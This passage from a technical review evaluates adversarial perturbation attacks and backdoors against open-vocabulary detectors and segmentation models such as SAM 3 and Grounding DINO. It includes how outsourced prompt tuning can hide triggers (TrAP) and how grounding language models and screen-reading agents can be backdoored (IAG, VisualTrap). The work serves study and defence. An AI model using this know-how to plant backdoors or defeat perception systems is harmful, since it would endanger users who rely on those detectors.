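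Broader words such as "vehicle" are hard to assess from these tests. OWL-ViT's AP on COCO drops to 29.0 with such words, but Thakur and Singhal scored the detections against the original category alone. If that category is "bicycle" and the detector correctly boxes a bus as a vehicle, the bus counts as an error. So the low score doesn't show that "vehicle" would fail to find the truck.

### Do attacks carry over to new phrases?

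The most direct evidence on SAM 3 comes from Wang and colleagues, who varied the prompts used to compute their universal perturbation. They always tested it with phrases, on images they had not used for training.

| Prompts used to compute the perturbation | Average mask AP | Average cgF1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.43 | 50.32 |
| One phrase per picture | 46.00 | 39.43 |
| Two phrases | 37.15 | 31.16 |
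| Three phrases | 24.91 | 29.72 |
| Four phrases | 18.73 | 20.49 |
| Four phrases, shuffled between pictures | 27.71 | 30.21 |
| 4-by-4 grid of points | 27.94 | 29.93 |
| 8-by-8 grid of points | 26.42 | 29.39 |

Each added phrase strengthens the attack, and the trend hasn't levelled off at four phrases. But the phrases for a picture name different things in it, such as "dog" and "lamp post", so the results show the benefit of attacking more concepts at once. They provide little evidence about whether an attack on "truck" also defeats a synonym such as "lorry".

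The last three rows suggest that the attacker doesn't need to guess the phrase. After shuffling, most phrases probably named something absent from their picture, yet the perturbation still removed more than half of SAM 3's accuracy. The perturbations computed with points, which involve no words, did too. All prompts share the same image features, so damage to those features affects phrases the attacker never considered.

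This doesn't explain why a single correct phrase did so much worse than four shuffled ones. The attack's feature term uses no phrase, so it should have contributed equally to both. Using four phrases, even wrong ones, lets the attack target more of SAM 3's outputs at each update, which may explain some of the difference. Chance may also play a part, since the paper doesn't show how much results vary between perturbations computed the same way.

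### New descriptions of the same object

In referring segmentation, a related task, the model outlines the one object that a description identifies. *MBA* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) attacks three such models and tests the attack only with descriptions that were not used to compute it. Two of the models, EVF-SAM and EVF-SAM2, add a text encoder to SAM and SAM 2. The third, DMMI, isn't based on SAM.

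The researchers took 750 images from each of three datasets and computed a separate perturbation for each image, with a budget of 16/255. They used one description per object to compute the attack and tested it on the rest, about four times as many. An attack succeeds if the mask predicted for the perturbed image has less than 30 per cent as many pixels as the true mask. The table gives success rates on RefCOCO in per cent.

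| Prompts used to compute the attack | EVF-SAM | EVF-SAM2 | DMMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks (best of two methods) | 6.0 | 0.8 | – |
| One description | 36.6 | 16.0 | 43.1 |
| One description per object | 81.7 | 26.4 | 66.0 |
| One per object, with altered text vectors | 84.1 | 34.6 | 71.0 |

The large improvement from one description to one per object mixes two effects. If a picture shows three people and the attacker uses a description of only one, the test descriptions of the other two have new wording and also refer to new objects. The row for one description per object tests wording alone better, because the attack has already covered every object. In that row, the mask on EVF-SAM falls below the 30 per cent limit for about four out of five new descriptions.

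The last row is the full attack, which approximates the worst-case problem. Words can't change by small amounts, so Chen and colleagues alter the vectors that the text encoder produces. They shift these vectors, within a limit, to make the object easier to segment, and then adjust the picture to defeat the altered vectors too. This adds 2 to 8 percentage points. It isn't clear how much of that comes from the altered text, because the paper describes ten picture steps in total and one text step for every ten picture steps, so the text would change only once.

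Longer descriptions offer little protection. The full attack succeeds against EVF-SAM 79.1 per cent of the time on RefCOCOg, which has more detailed descriptions. The perturbation budget matters much more. In a further test, whose figures match those for DMMI on RefCOCOg, the full attack's success rate falls from 63.5 per cent at 16/255 to 30.6 per cent at 8/255 and 10.8 per cent at 4/255. Unforeseen wording may therefore help the defender when the perturbation has to be faint, but the test doesn't show whether known wording would also be harder to attack at those budgets.

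An attack on shared features seems to carry over well from clicks to words, unlike an attack that only targets the masks for given clicks. This may explain why the clicks row seems to contradict the result on SAM 3, where perturbations computed with points worked well against phrases. Chen and colleagues borrowed two attacks, by Zhang and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, that only suppress the masks SAM produces for given clicks. Shen and colleagues' attack also did almost nothing to SAM 3's text prompts in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The point-grid versions of Universal Concept Disruption probably kept that attack's other losses, including the one on image features.

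### Words, clicks and boxes

*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* tests click and box prompts on the same videos. The table shows SAM 3's mIoU (%) before and after the AdvPCS attack.

| Videos | Clicks, before | Clicks, after | Boxes, before | Boxes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS | 85.3 | 6.3 | 88.3 | 39.6 |
| MOSE | 69.1 | 8.2 | 75.2 | 25.2 |
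| DAVIS | 69.7 | 7.9 | 88.1 | 41.1 |

Under AdvPCS, SAM 3 keeps between a third and a half of its accuracy with box prompts and about a tenth with clicks, even though the attack gave boxes five times the weight in one of its losses. Boxes also held up better under UAP-SAM2, the earlier attack on SAM 2, with scores on DAVIS of 57.0 for boxes and 24.2 for clicks. They were harder to attack on the original SAM too. On the smaller EfficientSAM3, however, clicks held up better under AdvPCS, scoring 30.7 per cent on DAVIS compared with 23.8 for boxes.

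More clicks help SAM 3 a little under attack. Its mIoU, averaged over the three collections, rises from 7.5 per cent with one click to 15.7 with two and 20.6 with four, then slips to 19.7 with five. A user who keeps clicking on the dog therefore recovers only a small part of its outline.

The paper also says that text prompts are the most vulnerable type, and suggests this is because they rely more on high-level meaning. The main results can't support this ranking, because they give text scores only for SA-Co, the collection that supplied the training frames, and click and box scores only for the other three collections. Tests of the attack's individual parts cover all three prompt types on SA-Co, but not on unfamiliar videos. The difference in the main results could come from the prompt type, the familiar images, or both. Testing all three prompt types on the same unfamiliar videos would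 separate these explanations.

Other results suggest that familiarity matters. With text prompts, SAM 3 kept between 24 and 48 per cent of its AP on five datasets under Universal Concept Disruption, and the full attack on EVF-SAM2 succeeded for only about a third of the descriptions. The attacks had different budgets and training, so they are only loosely comparable, but performance with text prompts doesn't always collapse.

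### Every extra label is another chance of an error

For false detections, a longer list of labels looks like a gift to the attacker. Suppose that for each absent object on the list, an altered picture has a probability q of producing at least one false box. With N such labels, the probability of at least one false box anywhere is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If q is 0.5 per cent, this gives 1.5 per cent for three labels, 33 per cent for 80 labels (the length of COCO's list) and over 99 per cent for the 1,203 labels of LVIS. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

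The formula assumes that errors on different labels are independent, which is unlikely. A patch of pavement that resembles a truck probably also resembles a van and a bus. If labels always fail together in groups of ten, 80 labels give only eight independent chances of an error, and the probability falls from 33 to 4 per cent. For 1,203 labels, it falls from over 99 to about 45 per cent.

Thakur and Singhal measured a quantity similar to q on unattacked pictures. They queried OWL-ViT for categories absent from the labels of 100 COCO pictures, using a threshold of 0.10. It returned a box for 649 of 17,947 queries, or 3.6 per cent. At that rate, 80 independent labels would produce at least one false box in about 95 per cent of pictures, although raising the threshold to 0.35 would remove many of these boxes.

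The errors in the same test were far from independent. The queries covered 2,799 pairs of a picture and an absent category, each with about six wordings. If each wording had failed independently 3.6 per cent of the time, about 21 per cent of the pairs would have had some wordings that returned a box and others that didn't, but only 6 per cent did. Wordings for the same category evidently tend to succeed or fail together, and some categories are probably more error-prone than others. Errors for different categories should be less closely linked, but the test doesn't measure that.

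False boxes lower accuracy even with only 30 labels. When Thakur and Singhal used each category's standard name and asked only for categories in the picture, Grounding DINO scored 83.3 on COCO and OWL-ViT scored 62.3. When they asked for all 30 categories in every picture, the scores fell to 59.0 and 50.1.

An attacker who wants any false alarm can also choose the easiest target, because only one score has to cross the threshold. The smallest OWL-ViT compares 576 regions with every label, so 80 labels give 46,080 scores and 1,203 labels give 692,928. An attacker who wants a false "truck" gains nothing from the other labels. None of the attacks on SAM 3 or on referring segmentation tries to cause false detections, so q has not been measured for deliberately altered pictures.

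### Separate scores and competing labels

The calculation above applies when a detector scores each label separately, as OWL-ViT and GLIP do. In OWL-ViT, adding "van" to the list can't hide the truck, but it can add a false box.

CLIP normally makes labels compete. It converts raw scores sᵢ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose a region has raw scores of 2 for "truck" and 1 for "van". The probability for "truck" is 0.73. Adding "lorry" with a score of 2 lowers it to 0.42, and adding "pickup" with 1.5 lowers it to 0.34. A system with a threshold of 0.35 now misses the truck, although the picture hasn't changed. If the detector scored each label independently, the probability for "truck" would have stayed at 0.88.

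Competition between labels also affects false detections. If a region of bare pavement scores about equally for 80 labels, each gets a probability of about 0.01, and none passes the threshold. A long list can therefore suppress false detections while making misses more likely. However, a system that always takes the best label, with no threshold and no "none of these" option, will still assign a label to the pavement.

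In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how adding names to the label list affects accuracy in image classification. One version of CLIP classified pictures of insects with 81.2 per cent accuracy when the list contained only insects, but with 57.0 per cent accuracy when 19 other groups of names were added. For flowers, the average loss was only half a percentage point, so the damage depends on whether the new names resemble the old ones. They also found that three deliberately chosen names could cut accuracy sharply. An attacker who can add words to the list may therefore be able to cause errors without altering the picture.

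GLIP and Grounding DINO score each label separately at the end, but names in the same prompt can affect the image features earlier. *Task-Agnostic Incremental Vision-Language Object Detection via Prompt Augmentation and Distribution-Aware Fusion* (2026) tested prompts that combined the categories of many tasks. The researchers deleted every prediction for a category from another task, so extra false boxes couldn't lower the score. Two adapted detectors, ZiRa and DitHub, still became significantly worse at finding the target categories. Long prompts can therefore cause misses as well as false detections in such models.

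Very long lists don't fit into one prompt. According to *SL-Ground* (2026), Grounding DINO needs 31 prompts for the category names of miniLVIS, a smaller version of LVIS. The test software joined the outputs without removing duplicates across prompts, which gave up to 9,300 predictions per picture and overlapping boxes with different labels. Splitting the list limits how many names can interfere with "truck", but gives the detector more chances to produce false boxes. Once the list is split, its order can also matter because it determines which names share a prompt.

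### Which side gains from each failure

When an attack tries to make the model miss an object, free wording helps the defender in principle, but only slightly in most of the white-box tests. The attacker can't list every phrase a user might type, but those phrases depend on shared image features that the attacker can damage. The advantage may be larger against weak perturbations and on models such as EVF-SAM2, where even the full attack failed for most descriptions. No published test appears to measure how often "lorry" and "vehicle" still find a truck after an attack on the prompt "truck", which is the evidence needed to support the case for the defender. Using several phrases at once is a possible defence, but it also adds each phrase's false boxes.

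For hallucinations, the number of labels matters more than whether the vocabulary is open. A long list of separately scored labels favours the attacker, so an open vocabulary helps the attacker if the operator asks for everything. A detector with a fixed list always scores all its categories, but an open-vocabulary detector lets an operator who needs only trucks and cyclists ask for just those, which favours the defender.

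Rewording alone rarely moves a detector's box far. In Thakur and Singhal's COCO tests, when a detector found an object with both of two equivalent wordings, the two boxes had an average IoU of 0.91 for Grounding DINO and at least 0.95 for the other three detectors. Rewording has a larger effect when a system must choose a single region. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026), such a system chose different regions for "a person" and "a human" in 17 per cent of 263 pictures, although the candidate boxes were the same.

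When two people have similar scores, an attacker may be able to make the model choose the wrong one by slightly raising that person's score, but the change would have to work for whatever phrase the user types. The cross-text experiments don't test this because Chen and colleagues measure success by the size of the mask, so a mask of the right size on the wrong person counts as a failed attack.

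## Can a model be compromised before its user receives it?

Yes. Someone who adapts a detector for a customer can plant a backdoor in it, and the detector can still outperform the public model on the customer's pictures. Raj and Arora showed this for Grounding DINO and GLIP in the first study of backdoors in open-vocabulary detectors, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. Other researchers have planted backdoors in SAM, SAM 2 and language models that locate objects.

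### Why adaptation is an opening

An attacker could put a backdoor in Grounding DINO by tampering with its original training data, but few people have access to that data. It is easier to tamper with the model while it is being adapted to a specialised task. The public model does poorly on some specialised pictures, scoring an mAP of only 28.3 on a collection of aquarium animals, and training on a few hundred labelled examples can raise that score by 20 points. A user who lacks the equipment or skills may pay an outside firm to do this training, and the firm could add a backdoor before delivering the model.

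The firm can use prompt tuning, which leaves the public weights unchanged and trains some extra vectors that the model processes together with the picture and the category names. These vectors are separate from the words a user types. In Raj and Arora's experiments, this required training about 0.2 million numbers, compared with 21 to 36 million for retraining parts of the detector. The user keeps the public weights and receives only the added vectors. Comparing the weights with the original download would not reveal the backdoor, because it is entirely in the added vectors, which don't spell out words that anyone could inspect.

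### Training two behaviours at once

The attack is called TrAP, for trigger-aware prompt tuning. In the image encoder, it adds 50 learned vectors at every layer, next to the vectors for the image regions. In the text encoder, it puts four learned vectors in front of each category name. A small network also computes a vector π from the picture and adds it to each of the four, so the input for "bus" becomes

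[q₁ + π, q₂ + π, q₃ + π, q₄ + π, w_bus]

where w_bus is the ordinary vector for the word. Because π depends on the picture, a trigger in the picture can change how the model represents "bus".

The trigger is a small patch whose colours start out random. Suppose the attacker wants the detector to label anything with the patch on it as a bus, and one training picture shows a motorcycle. Training minimises

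L(θ, δ) = L_clean(θ) + λ L_trigger(θ, δ)

The first term is Grounding DINO's usual loss on the unaltered picture, with the correct label "motorcycle". The second is the same loss on a copy with the patch in the middle of the motorcycle and the label changed to "bus". θ stands for the learned vectors and the small network, and δ for the colours of the patch. λ is set to 1, so the two terms count equally. Each step adjusts θ and δ together, whereas an attacker who makes an ordinary adversarial patch can adjust only δ. To make buses disappear instead, the attacker puts the patch on buses and deletes their labels.

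A very small patch has little influence on the loss, so the model learns slowly from it. TrAP therefore starts with a patch that has 20 per cent of the object's width and height, then reduces both to 10 per cent for the last 5 of the 15 epochs. This shrinks the patch from 4 per cent of the area of the object's box to 1 per cent. The benefit is uncertain. On pictures of vehicles, the success rate was 0.79 with the shrinking patch and 0.75 with a small patch throughout, but elsewhere in the paper the full method also scores 0.75 on the same pictures.

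### Motorcycles labelled as buses

Raj and Arora tested the attack on six small datasets. The success rate is the share of triggered objects that the detector boxes correctly but labels as the target, with a confidence above 0.5. The three mAP columns show results for the public Grounding DINO, the adapted model, and the adapted model on images with triggers.

| Dataset (target) | Test pictures | Public | Adapted | With triggers | Success rate |
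|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (bus) | 250 | 61.5 | 64.9 | 15.2 | 0.79 |
| Aquarium (jellyfish) | 127 | 28.3 | 48.0 | 17.3 | 0.88 |
| Aerial Drone (car) | 15 | 15.1 | 46.0 | 9.6 | 0.83 |
| Shellfish (lobster) | 116 | 48.9 | 58.5 | 16.5 | 0.75 |
| Thermal (person) | 41 | 54.2 | 78.2 | 55.0 | 0.92 |
| Mushrooms (chanterelle) | 5 | 65.8 | 90.2 | 82.3 | 1.00 |

The adapted detector beats the public one on all six datasets, so a user who checks its accuracy on clean pictures would have no reason to be suspicious. Adaptation without a backdoor might have done slightly better, as prompt tuning of the text branch did on Vehicles, where it reached 66.8. But the user can't make that comparison with only the version the firm delivered.

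The perfect score on Mushrooms is the least convincing result in the table. The test set has only five pictures, and the triggers hardly lower mAP. In the paper's example, the adapted detector calls the other species a chanterelle even without a trigger, and the dataset is listed in the caption as a failure for every method. The success rate includes errors that the detector would make anyway. Thermal is stronger evidence than its mAP suggests, because it has only two categories and the triggers are placed only on dogs. Even a perfect attack could leave the score for people, and therefore about half the mAP, intact.

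Most of the backdoor seems to be in the image branch. The success rate on Vehicles was 0.64 with learned vectors only in the image branch, compared with 0.08 with them only in the text branch.

On GLIP, success rates range from 0.84 to 1.00 in the main results. A second table in the appendix reports the experiment again, and its figures closely match on Vehicles, Aquarium and Shellfish but not on the smallest datasets. For Mushrooms, the triggers lower mAP from 90.2 to 35.1 in one table and raise it from 83.3 to 90.0 in the other. The results on the three larger datasets are therefore more reliable.

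Raj and Arora also made Grounding DINO detect objects that weren't there, which no published perturbation attack seems to have done. They trained it to report a 200-by-200-pixel bus wherever the trigger appeared, and it did so for 94 per cent of the triggers on the Vehicles dataset. The attack still requires the user to prompt for buses.

### Why a disappearance rate of 1.0 means little

For disappearance attacks, the success rate is the share of triggered objects that the detector fails to report with confidence above 0.5. TrAP scores 1.00 on five datasets and 0.90 on Aerial Drone. But the version with learned vectors only in the text branch scores 1.00 on all six, even though on Vehicles the trigger leaves its AP for buses unchanged at 78.6.

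Suppose a detector finds ten buses in clean pictures and gives each a confidence of 0.4, higher than any false box. Its AP is perfect, because AP depends only on the order of the scores. Even if the trigger changes nothing, all ten buses score below 0.5 and count as vanished in the success rate. Raj and Arora acknowledge this problem and attribute many of the high success rates to detectors that suppress the target with or without the trigger.

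They recommend comparing the target's AP on clean images with its AP on triggered ones. An attack counts as successful if the trigger at least halves the AP and the clean AP is higher than the public model's. The table shows the result of applying this rule to TrAP on Grounding DINO.

| Dataset | Public | Adapted, clean | Adapted, with triggers | Fall | Counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
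| Vehicles | 78.5 | 83.5 | 6.8 | 92% | Yes |
| Aquarium | 27.5 | 51.4 | 3.6 | 93% | Yes |
| Aerial Drone | 25.1 | 39.8 | 35.2 | 12% | No |
| Shellfish | 36.1 | 58.4 | 6.9 | 88% | Yes |
| Thermal | 42.7 | 63.9 | 24.6 | 61% | Yes |
| Mushrooms | 51.0 | 80.4 | 26.3 | 67% | Yes |

Five of the six datasets pass. Four are reasonably clear successes, but Mushrooms is doubtful again because its triggered AP has a standard deviation of 20 points over three runs.

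The AP comparison can also miss a real attack, since a trigger could push every bus's score below the operator's threshold without changing the ranking of the boxes. A better measure would be the number of buses that the detector finds without the trigger but misses with it, at the operator's threshold.

### Dropping, masking and rewording

Raj and Arora tested three defences that a user could apply without retraining, all against misclassification attacks on Vehicles. The first blanks out random 16-by-16-pixel squares. Blanking 20 per cent of the squares reduced the attack's success rate from 0.79 to 0.75. Blanking half reduced it to 0.63 but also cut clean mAP from 64.9 to 43.9, which few users would accept.

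The second defence, PAD, looks for suspicious patches and masks them. It increased the attack's success rate from 0.48 to 0.50 because it often masked part of the object instead of the trigger. This test used a checkerboard pattern as the trigger, so it doesn't show whether PAD would find the patch that TrAP learns.

The third defence changes the name of the target in the prompt, an option that users of a fixed-label detector don't have.

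| Name in the prompt | Clean mAP | mAP with triggers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 64.9 | 15.1 | 0.79 |
| Buses | 64.0 | 24.3 | 0.71 |
| Omnibus | 63.5 | 30.3 | 0.49 |
| A Bus | 62.9 | 29.4 | 0.04 |

The added word in "A Bus" nearly eliminates the false buses and lowers clean mAP by 2 points, but mAP on the triggered pictures is still less than half its clean value. Part of that score comes from real buses, which had no triggers on them. The detector no longer reports the motorcycle as a bus with high confidence, but it evidently often fails to report it as a motorcycle either, so the defence may be no improvement for a robot that has to avoid motorcycles.

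Raj and Arora suspect that the attack had become too closely fitted to the exact name "Bus", and expect that training on several variations of each name would make it work again, but they left testing this for future work. The test also favours the defender because it rewords only the target's name. A real user wouldn't know which category the attacker had chosen, so they would have to reword every category name, which might reduce accuracy further.

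Another option is to throw away the learned vectors and go back to the public model, which would lower mAP by only 3 points on Vehicles but by 20 on Aquarium.

### From BadSAM to SAM 2

The first backdoor for promptable segmentation came within weeks of SAM's release. *BadSAM* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who publishes an "improved" SAM for a task the original does badly, such as outlining camouflaged animals. The attacker adds small trainable layers, called adapters, and leaves most of the original weights unchanged. In a tenth of the training pictures, the researchers pasted a Hello Kitty icon into the lower right corner and replaced the correct mask with one that covered only the icon.

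On clean pictures, the tampered model scored 0.83 for how well the structure of its masks matched the correct ones, close to the 0.85 of a SAM adapted without tampering. On pictures with the icon, its masks matched the icon with a score of 0.92. The average error per pixel, 0.01, is weaker evidence because the icon covers at most 15 per cent of the picture's width and height, or about 2 per cent of its area, so an empty mask would have an error of only about 0.02. Guan and colleagues still described the results as preliminary in the two-page version they published in 2024, which covers one dataset and doesn't vary the user's prompt.

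The same method mostly fails on SAM 2. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the model on triggered frames paired with empty masks, but the trigger removed the object in at most about 4 per cent of frames. They found that clean and triggered frames produced similar gradients in the image encoder, with an average cosine of about 0.27, so the encoder never learned to treat the trigger differently from other image content.

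Their attack, BadVSFM, trains the image encoder and the mask decoder in separate stages. The first stage changes only the encoder, pulling the vectors of every triggered frame towards those of one chosen picture while keeping the vectors of clean frames where a clean reference model puts them. The average cosine between the gradients then becomes −0.21. The second stage changes only the decoder, so that the chosen picture's vectors produce an empty mask for any click, box or mask prompt. The table gives results on the DAVIS videos, with a faint square of random texture as the trigger and 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. The accuracy columns show the average of mask IoU and outline accuracy.

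| Prompt | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, BadVSFM | Success, one stage | Success, BadVSFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 52.6 | 41.1 | 3.4% | 95.3% |
| Box | 72.9 | 58.3 | 0% | 94.1% |
| Mask | 74.0 | 64.3 | 0% | 66.1% |

Box prompts gave SAM 2 almost no protection against this attack, although they often resist perturbations better than clicks do. The attacker had trained the decoder on both boxes and clicks. A complete mask of the object on the first frame gave more protection, but raising the share of poisoned data to 15 per cent increased a similar attack's success rate with mask prompts from 48 to 74 per cent.

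The attack lowers accuracy on clean DAVIS videos by 10 to 15 points, enough for a careful user to notice. The loss was smaller on LVOS, a collection of longer videos. Zhang and colleagues say that the attack largely preserves clean performance, which is true compared with the failed backdoors, since they lost about as much. When the attack was tested, the trigger was in every frame, so the results don't show how a single triggered frame would affect SAM 2's memory.

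An attacker may be able to compromise a model without having access to it. *Poisoning the Pixels* assumes only that the attacker can slip altered images and labels into the victim's training data, and reports successful backdoors in SAM as well as in ordinary segmentation models. It also describes triggers that work only under a further condition. For example, a sticker might make a car vanish from the model's output only if the car is red, so testing the sticker on a blue car would not reveal the backdoor.

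### Grounding models that find what the attacker names

TrAP's target is fixed during training. In *IAG*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that lets the attacker choose a new target for each picture. They attacked language models that return box coordinates for a given phrase. In one example, the user asks for the French fries and the model returns a box around the hamburger.

A second network takes the picture and the attacker's phrase, "hamburger", and produces the trigger, a faint pattern that covers the whole picture. Li and colleagues trained this network together with the language model, using poisoned examples in which the question names one object and the answer gives the box of another. The pattern typically changes colour values by about 6 out of 255, which is similar to the perturbations in earlier sections.

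On RefCOCO, LLaVA drew the box around the attacker's object in 59 per cent of cases, InternVL in 67 per cent and Ferret in 49 per cent. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most about 2 points. On screenshots of web pages, which can contain hundreds of buttons and links, the attack succeeded in 26 to 35 per cent of cases.

Li and colleagues also tried PGD on untampered models, with a budget of 8/255, to show that the backdoor was necessary. The attack succeeded only 5 per cent of the time on InternVL. But they used 50 steps, each one-fiftieth of the budget, so a colour value could reach its limit only if every step pushed it in the same direction. Gao and colleagues swapped 30 per cent of boxes on MiniGPT-v2 without a backdoor, using twice the budget and 100 steps. The backdoor probably does help, but by less than Li and colleagues' comparison suggests.

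Retraining the compromised InternVL on clean data lowered the attack's success rate only from 67 to 64 per cent. JPEG compression lowered it to 58 per cent but also reduced clean accuracy by about 15 points.

*VisualTrap* (2025) uses a simpler trigger against agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Its poisoned training examples pair a normal description of a button with the location of a 20-by-20-pixel patch of noise, so the model learns to point at the patch whatever the instruction is. The attacker plants this backdoor while the model is learning to locate things on a screen, before anyone trains it for particular tasks. The paper reports that the backdoor survives that later training, so a developer who does all the task-specific training in-house could still inherit it from the starting model.

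## Do the attacks work on unseen models and in the physical world?

Attacks computed on SAM often work on models fine-tuned from it, and an attack on SAM 3 works about as well on its update, SAM 3.1. There is little evidence that such attacks work on unrelated models, and less about how well they work in front of a real camera. Grounding DINO often fails to find a person wearing an adversarial patch, but the researchers who showed this had the model's weights and pasted the patch into photographs digitally.

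### Why public weights matter

If a developer connects Grounding DINO to SAM without changing either model, the attacker has the exact weights. An attacker targeting a version of SAM that a hospital has fine-tuned on private images must instead compute the perturbation on a closely related model, and it may not fool the target.

Developers who fine-tune SAM typically adjust the image encoder only a little, to keep what it has learned, and train a new mask decoder from scratch. A perturbation aimed at the original decoder's masks therefore targets a part the fine-tuned model no longer has. The encoder is a better target, but *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* still described the transfer of encoder attacks to fine-tuned models as "barely verified" in 2025.

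### From SAM to models for organs, shadows and camouflage

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest test of this kind in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*. They altered pictures using only the public SAM, then tested them on three kinds of model fine-tuned to outline shadows, camouflaged animals and objects, or organs in CT scans. The attacker has the original picture but not the fine-tuned weights or the private training data.

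The main obstacle is that fine-tuning changes the gradient. A network's gradient is a product with one factor per layer, so small changes in several layers can reverse its direction. Suppose that, for one colour value in the image, three layers of SAM have the factors 1.0, 0.5 and −0.2, which multiply to −0.10. If fine-tuning adds 0.3 to each, the product becomes 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about +0.10. An attacker who sees only the original model would then move the colour value the wrong way.

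Xia and colleagues deal with this by attacking many imaginary versions of the encoder. If Δᵢ is the difference between the altered and clean pictures' features after layer i, a plain encoder attack maximises the size of the last difference, Δₘ. Their version maximises

L = ‖ Δₘ + 1/(m − 1) · Σᵢ εᵢ Δᵢ ‖

where the sum covers the earlier layers and each εᵢ is random noise. The noise stands in for the unknown changes made by fine-tuning. A direction that raises L under many random draws has a better chance of also working on the real fine-tuned model.

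They also prepare a starting perturbation in advance, using 20,000 ordinary photographs. For each photograph, one copy of the perturbation takes five normal attack steps, and another changes only as much as it must to fool the encoder. The average of the two then becomes the new starting perturbation. This is meant to give a perturbation that already does some damage to most pictures and adapts quickly to a new one. The attack on a given picture then uses ten steps and a budget of 10/255. For the smallest SAM, this takes about a third of a second on a single graphics card.

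The table compares this attack, UMI-GRAT, with a basic iterated attack on SAM's encoder and with the best of five existing transfer methods, one of which is the basic attack. For organs, the score is the Dice overlap in per cent. For shadows, it is the average of the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, so a higher score means more damage. The last three rows show how well the structure of the masks matches that of the correct masks, on a scale up to 1.

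| Task | No attack | Basic attack | Best existing attack | UMI-GRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans | 81.9 | 40.8 | 25.7 | 5.2 |
| Shadows | 1.4 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 12.5 |
| Camouflage, COD10K | 0.883 | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.360 |
| Camouflage, CAMO | 0.847 | 0.331 | 0.310 | 0.329 |
| Camouflage, CHAMELEON | 0.896 | 0.352 | 0.327 | 0.332 |

The CT result is the most striking because the scans look nothing like SAM's training photographs, and the model still loses nearly all its accuracy. Xia and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately. The noisy loss alone lowered the organ score from 40.8 to 6.3, while the prepared starting point alone lowered it only to 37.5, so the 20,000 photographs contribute little here.

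On camouflaged objects, the basic attack does almost as much damage as the new one. The images are ordinary photographs and the task is close to what SAM was trained for, so fine-tuning probably changed the encoder little. Xia and colleagues' measurements of the encoder's features fit this explanation. The basic attack moved the camouflage model's features almost as far as it had moved SAM's, but it moved the organ and shadow models' features much less.

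The shadow model's error of 12.5 means that it still gets most pixels right, since a model that marked nothing as shadow would have an error of 50. Combining UMI-GRAT with one of the older methods raised the error to 34, a serious failure, but on the CT scans the same combination did less damage than UMI-GRAT alone.

The attacker also benefits from knowing which SAM the developer started from. The organ model uses the smallest version and the other two use the largest, and the paper doesn't state whether the attacker's copy matched in each case. A separate test on the unmodified SAM shows how much this can matter. Xia and colleagues ran SAM's automatic mode on 500 photographs and measured the mIoU that remained after UMI-GRAT, in per cent:

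| Perturbation computed on | Tested on smallest | Tested on middle | Tested on largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest SAM | 2.2 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Middle SAM | 23.1 | 2.4 | 28.7 |
| Largest SAM | 25.3 | 18.1 | 2.3 |

The attack is strongest when the source and target models are the same size, and the smallest model is the best source for attacks on the others. The method doesn't always improve transfer, since its perturbations from the middle-sized model transferred slightly worse than those of the basic attack.

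### SAM 3 and its close relatives

More recent evidence comes from the two universal attacks on SAM 3. Wang and colleagues computed the Universal Concept Disruption perturbation on SAM 3 and added it unchanged to the images given to SAM 3.1. SAM 3.1's average mask AP fell from 45.75 to 13.66.

| Dataset | SAM 3.1, no attack | SAM 3.1, attacked | Share kept by SAM 3.1 | Share kept by SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
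| SA-Co Gold | 59.87 | 14.43 | 24% | 28% |
| LVIS | 51.05 | 22.17 | 43% | 48% |
| RefCOCO | 32.94 | 11.24 | 34% | 24% |
| PhraseCut | 26.07 | 7.37 | 28% | 27% |
| OpenImages | 58.81 | 13.10 | 22% | 28% |
| Average | 45.75 | 13.66 | 30% | 32% |

SAM 3.1 kept about the same share of its accuracy as SAM 3, the model the perturbation was made for. Attacks normally weaken when the model changes, as they did between the sizes of the original SAM, so this result suggests that SAM 3.1's image features are very similar to SAM 3's. Wang and colleagues correctly call the test black-box because they used no gradients from SAM 3.1, but an attacker will rarely have such a close substitute for an unknown model. Installing an update may do nothing to stop an attack prepared for the previous version.

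*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* reports that AdvPCS also transfers between models. With text prompts on SA-Co, perturbations computed on one of SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3 lowered the scores of the others. The paper's main results for SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3 don't show transfer, because nothing indicates that those perturbations were computed on a different model. All three models are also related, since EfficientSAM3 was trained to imitate the SAM family. The researchers warn that AdvPCS may not work on SAM or SAM 2, which don't decide whether a concept is present.

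None of these tests measures transfer between model families, for example by giving Grounding DINO or OWL-ViT an image altered to fool SAM 3. The best evidence on unrelated models is still the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. Perturbations made using four fixed-label detectors reduced the mAP of GLIP and Grounding DINO by about 6 to 14 per cent. The attack was fairly weak even when it used the target's own weights, so a stronger one might transfer better, but these results do not justify expecting the near-total failures seen within the SAM family.

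### When a detector supplies the box

In Grounded SAM, Grounding DINO's boxes serve as SAM's prompts, so an attacker can target either model. SAM can correct small errors in the detector's output, such as a box slightly too large for a dog, but larger errors carry over. If the detector misses the dog, SAM doesn't outline it. If the detector reports a truck on bare pavement, SAM outlines part of the pavement and the software labels it "truck". SAM can't reject the label because it doesn't receive it. If the detector puts the "dog" box around a lamp post, SAM will probably outline the lamp post neatly, which may make the error more convincing.

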